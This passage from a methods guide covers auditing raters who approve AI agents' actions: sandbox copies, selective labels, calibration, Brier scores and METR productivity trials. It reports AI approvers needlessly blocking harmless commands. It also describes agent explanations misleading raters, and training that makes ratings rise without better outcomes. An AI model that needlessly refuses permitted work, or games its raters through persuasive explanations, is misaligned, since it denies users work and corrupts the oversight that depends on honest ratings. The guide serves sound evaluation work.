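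6. Give the log and the outcome together to a separate group who made no forecast, and ask them for the same score.

Raters should also list the harms they had in mind, but only after giving their numbers, because listing harms first could raise their estimates.

With separate numbers, the developer can check whether a score follows from the rater's own estimates. In the backup example, a rater with accurate estimates should score the deletion −1.1. If that rater scores it +1, they were either careless or counting something the form doesn't ask about.

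The separate group is useful because people who have already scored an action may stick to their answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students said they did. Suppose raters score the harmful actions 6 out of 10 beforehand and 5 afterwards, while the separate group gives them 3. The raters' scores fell by only 1 point, but the separate group's score is 3 points below the raters' first score, which suggests that the outcome had a large effect. The flood experiment also compared separate groups. The developer has to assign people to the groups at random, or the gap could reflect differences between the people in each group.

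### Running actions in a safe copy

For a software agent, the safe copy can be a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that takes a snapshot of the container, runs the proposed command with the network switched off, and reports what changed. If an AI approver then blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

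To test Caper, the researchers wrote 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the AI approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
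| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented harm but did not reduce needless refusals. Predicted outcomes could make those refusals look justified, so an audit should run the actions. The approvers in this test were all models, but a developer could give human raters similar pairs to find out whether they can tell a harmful action from a harmless one using the rating screen.

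A safe copy can't reproduce every consequence. Wu and colleagues warn that a command may behave differently on another run, and that malicious code could detect the test environment or delay its damage. With the network off, Caper can record an attempt to send data but not what would have happened after the data arrived.

The copy also can't show whether a user will want a deleted folder next month. But if a rater refused the deletion, the real folder still exists, and the developer can check a month later whether anyone has opened it. To learn how bad a loss is, the developer needs reports from users who have suffered one, or a measure that a program can calculate, such as hours of repair.

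### Refused actions have no outcomes

In normal use, a refused action never happens, so nobody learns whether refusing it was a mistake. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while evaluating an automatic system for small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there were no repayments to check when they had refused a loan that the system would have approved. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives bail and hiring as other examples. In hiring, an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed.

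Suppose an audit covers 200 actions, with these results.

| Raters' decision | Actions | Caused harm | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 160 | 12 | 148 |
| Refuse | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 200 | 24 | 176 |

A test on approved actions alone would have shown a harm rate of 7.5% but could not have detected any wrongful refusals. It would also be of little help in judging a more lenient automatic checker. If the checker would allow 25 of the 40 refused actions, the developer would know only that between 0 and 25 of those 25 would cause harm.

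Statistical corrections can fill this gap only with further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that cases with the same recorded facts carry the same risk whether or not anyone approved them, and that every kind of case has some chance of approval. Either assumption can fail with raters. They may refuse a request because of something the log doesn't record, and if they never let an agent access a database, there are no approved cases of that kind to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when no relevant facts are missing.

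*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes bail studies that compared lenient judges with strict ones, relying on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. A developer who assigns requests to raters at random could similarly use the outcomes of requests that lenient raters approved to estimate what would have happened if the requests that strict raters refused had been approved. But this doesn't work for requests that every rater refuses.

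Running a random sample of refused actions in the safe copy avoids these assumptions. Doctors can't run such a test. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes doctors can observe. It uses experts' guesses for the missing outcomes and evaluates those cases separately. A developer could do the same for actions that are hard to reproduce in a copy, such as emailing customers.

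Refusing the 28 harmless actions in the example wasn't necessarily a mistake. With the values from the backup example, allowing all 40 refused actions would score an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) = −5.3, so the raters were right to refuse them as a group. Calling the 28 refusals wrong because those actions turned out to be harmless would be outcome bias.

With those values, refusing is a mistake only if the chance of harm is below about 4.8%. To be 95% confident that a given kind of action is that safe, a developer would need about 60 runs of it without any harm. An audit of 200 actions of different kinds can suggest which refusals to investigate, but the developer will usually need more runs before telling raters to stop refusing.

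### Calibration and the Brier score

Raters are *calibrated* if harm follows about 5% of the actions to which they give a 5% chance of harm, 20% of those to which they give 20%, and so on. Suppose their forecasts for the 200 actions averaged 5%. In fact 24 actions, or 12%, caused harm, so the forecasts were 7 percentage points too low on average. The standard error of the harm rate is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.023,

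or 2.3 points. The gap is three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation treats the 200 actions as independent. Hossain and colleagues warn against treating the decisions in their approval experiment that way, because each person made several and the scenarios recurred. If the 200 actions came from 40 tasks, five from each, and outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 4 points, and a 7-point gap would be much weaker evidence. A developer should therefore take actions from as many different tasks as possible.

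The *Brier score* measures how far individual forecasts were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)².

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast chance of harm and the outcome, which is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose 24 of 200 actions caused harm. If the raters gave every action a 5% chance of harm, their score would be (24 × 0.95² + 176 × 0.05²) / 200 = 0.111. If they gave every action 12%, which is the true rate, it would be 0.106. The score hardly changes even though the first forecast was less than half the true rate, so a developer should also compare the average forecast with the actual rate of harm.

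Distinguishing the actions more likely to cause harm from the rest improves the score more. Suppose raters gave 50 of the actions a 40% chance of harm, and 20 of those caused harm. They gave the other 150 a 2.7% chance, and 4 of those caused harm. The average forecast would still be 12%, but the Brier score would fall to 0.079.

Brier scores from different sets of actions aren't comparable. When Hossain and colleagues scored people's confidence this way, they got 0.210 with a plain prompt and 0.143 with the consequence statement. Raters who answer "5%" to everything in the example score better than either, although their forecasts don't distinguish between actions. Their task is easier because most of the actions they rate are harmless, while half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe.

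### Whether explanations change the forecasts

The developer can't tell from the 7-point gap where the optimism came from. If they suspect the agent's explanations caused it, they can show raters the explanations for a random half of the actions and hide them for the rest. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Explanation shown | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 100 |
| Average forecast of harm | 3% | 7% |
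| Actions that caused harm | 12% | 12% |

The explanations lowered the forecasts by 4 points, but the actions were no safer. The explanations can't be the only problem, because forecasts made without them were still 5 points too low. The developer has to choose the halves at random, because an agent might explain itself mostly when a step is unusual, and the actions with explanations might then be riskier to begin with.

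Explanations can also make forecasts more accurate. A good explanation should lower the forecast harm for a harmless action and raise it for a harmful one, so the developer should analyze the two kinds separately. Because there are only 24 harmful actions, it would help to show each one to several raters with the explanation and to several others without it.

The developer should repeat this test after training on the ratings, because training may have made the explanations more persuasive. In the shopping experiments, immediate ratings predicted how well customers did with one chatbot but not with the other.

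### Measuring outcomes instead of asking about them

Asking users afterwards whether the agent had helped would take less work, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task.

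| | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The developers logged their own task times, and the logs seem to have been accurate. On tasks with suitable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings. So the developers could report how long a task took, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition, which nobody had observed. An audit can therefore ask users how long a repair took, but the agent's developer should estimate the agent's effect by comparing randomly assigned cases.

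The developers' forecasts also correlated with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. An AI developer who checks only whether raters rank actions correctly could miss a mistake like this.

Outside experts were even further off, although the researchers paid them for accuracy. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The payment shrank with the squared error but could not fall below zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this floor, forecasters might have earned more by giving a prediction they didn't believe.

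The same problem could affect raters whom a developer pays to forecast the hours lost to a harm. Suppose the payment is $1 minus the squared error in hours, with a minimum of zero. A rater thinks a deletion has a 60% chance of causing no loss and a 40% chance of causing a ten-hour loss, for an average of four hours. Answering "four" earns nothing in either case, while answering "zero" has a 60% chance of earning $1. Asking raters for probabilities and paying them by the Brier score avoids this, because the squared error never exceeds 1 and so the minimum never changes the payment.

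The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its slowdown can't be used to predict the effect of current ones. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

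These estimates are probably too low because of a problem much like selective labels. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

Later evidence points to larger gains, though much of it relies on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

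METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of held-back tasks by giving everyone the same task, making a training script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much either one sped people up compared with working without AI.

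### From results to corrections

The table gives a likely explanation for each pattern and the correction to try first. Several errors can produce the same pattern, so the developer should repeat the audit with new actions after changing the process.

| Pattern in the data | Likely error | Correction to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is more common than raters forecast | Optimism about the action | Show the measured harm rate for similar actions |
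| Raters' lists omit the harms that occurred | Raters didn't think of them | Add a checklist of harms, and take their probabilities from records |
| Harm is rarer than raters forecast | Pessimism, or a form that names too many rare harms | Ask how many of 100 similar actions would do harm, and describe success in as much detail as failure |
| Forecasts are similar for harmful and harmless actions | Raters can't tell what the action will do | Show the effects observed in a safe copy |
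| Forecasts fall when the agent explains itself, but harm doesn't | The explanation misleads raters | Collect the forecast before showing the explanation |
| Raters expect a loss to upset users more than users report | Impact bias | Ask about the moment of discovery and the whole week separately |
| Scores don't follow from raters' own probabilities and values | Inattention, or a consideration missing from the form | Ask what else affected the score |
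| People who know about the harm score the decision lower than people who don't | Outcome bias or hindsight bias | Have raters score a log that ends just before the action |
| Raters refuse a kind of action that almost never does harm | Excessive caution | Show the harm rate from sandboxed runs of refused actions |
| Ratings rise after training, but outcomes don't improve | Training has exploited errors in the forecasts | Show raters outcomes from a source the system can't influence |
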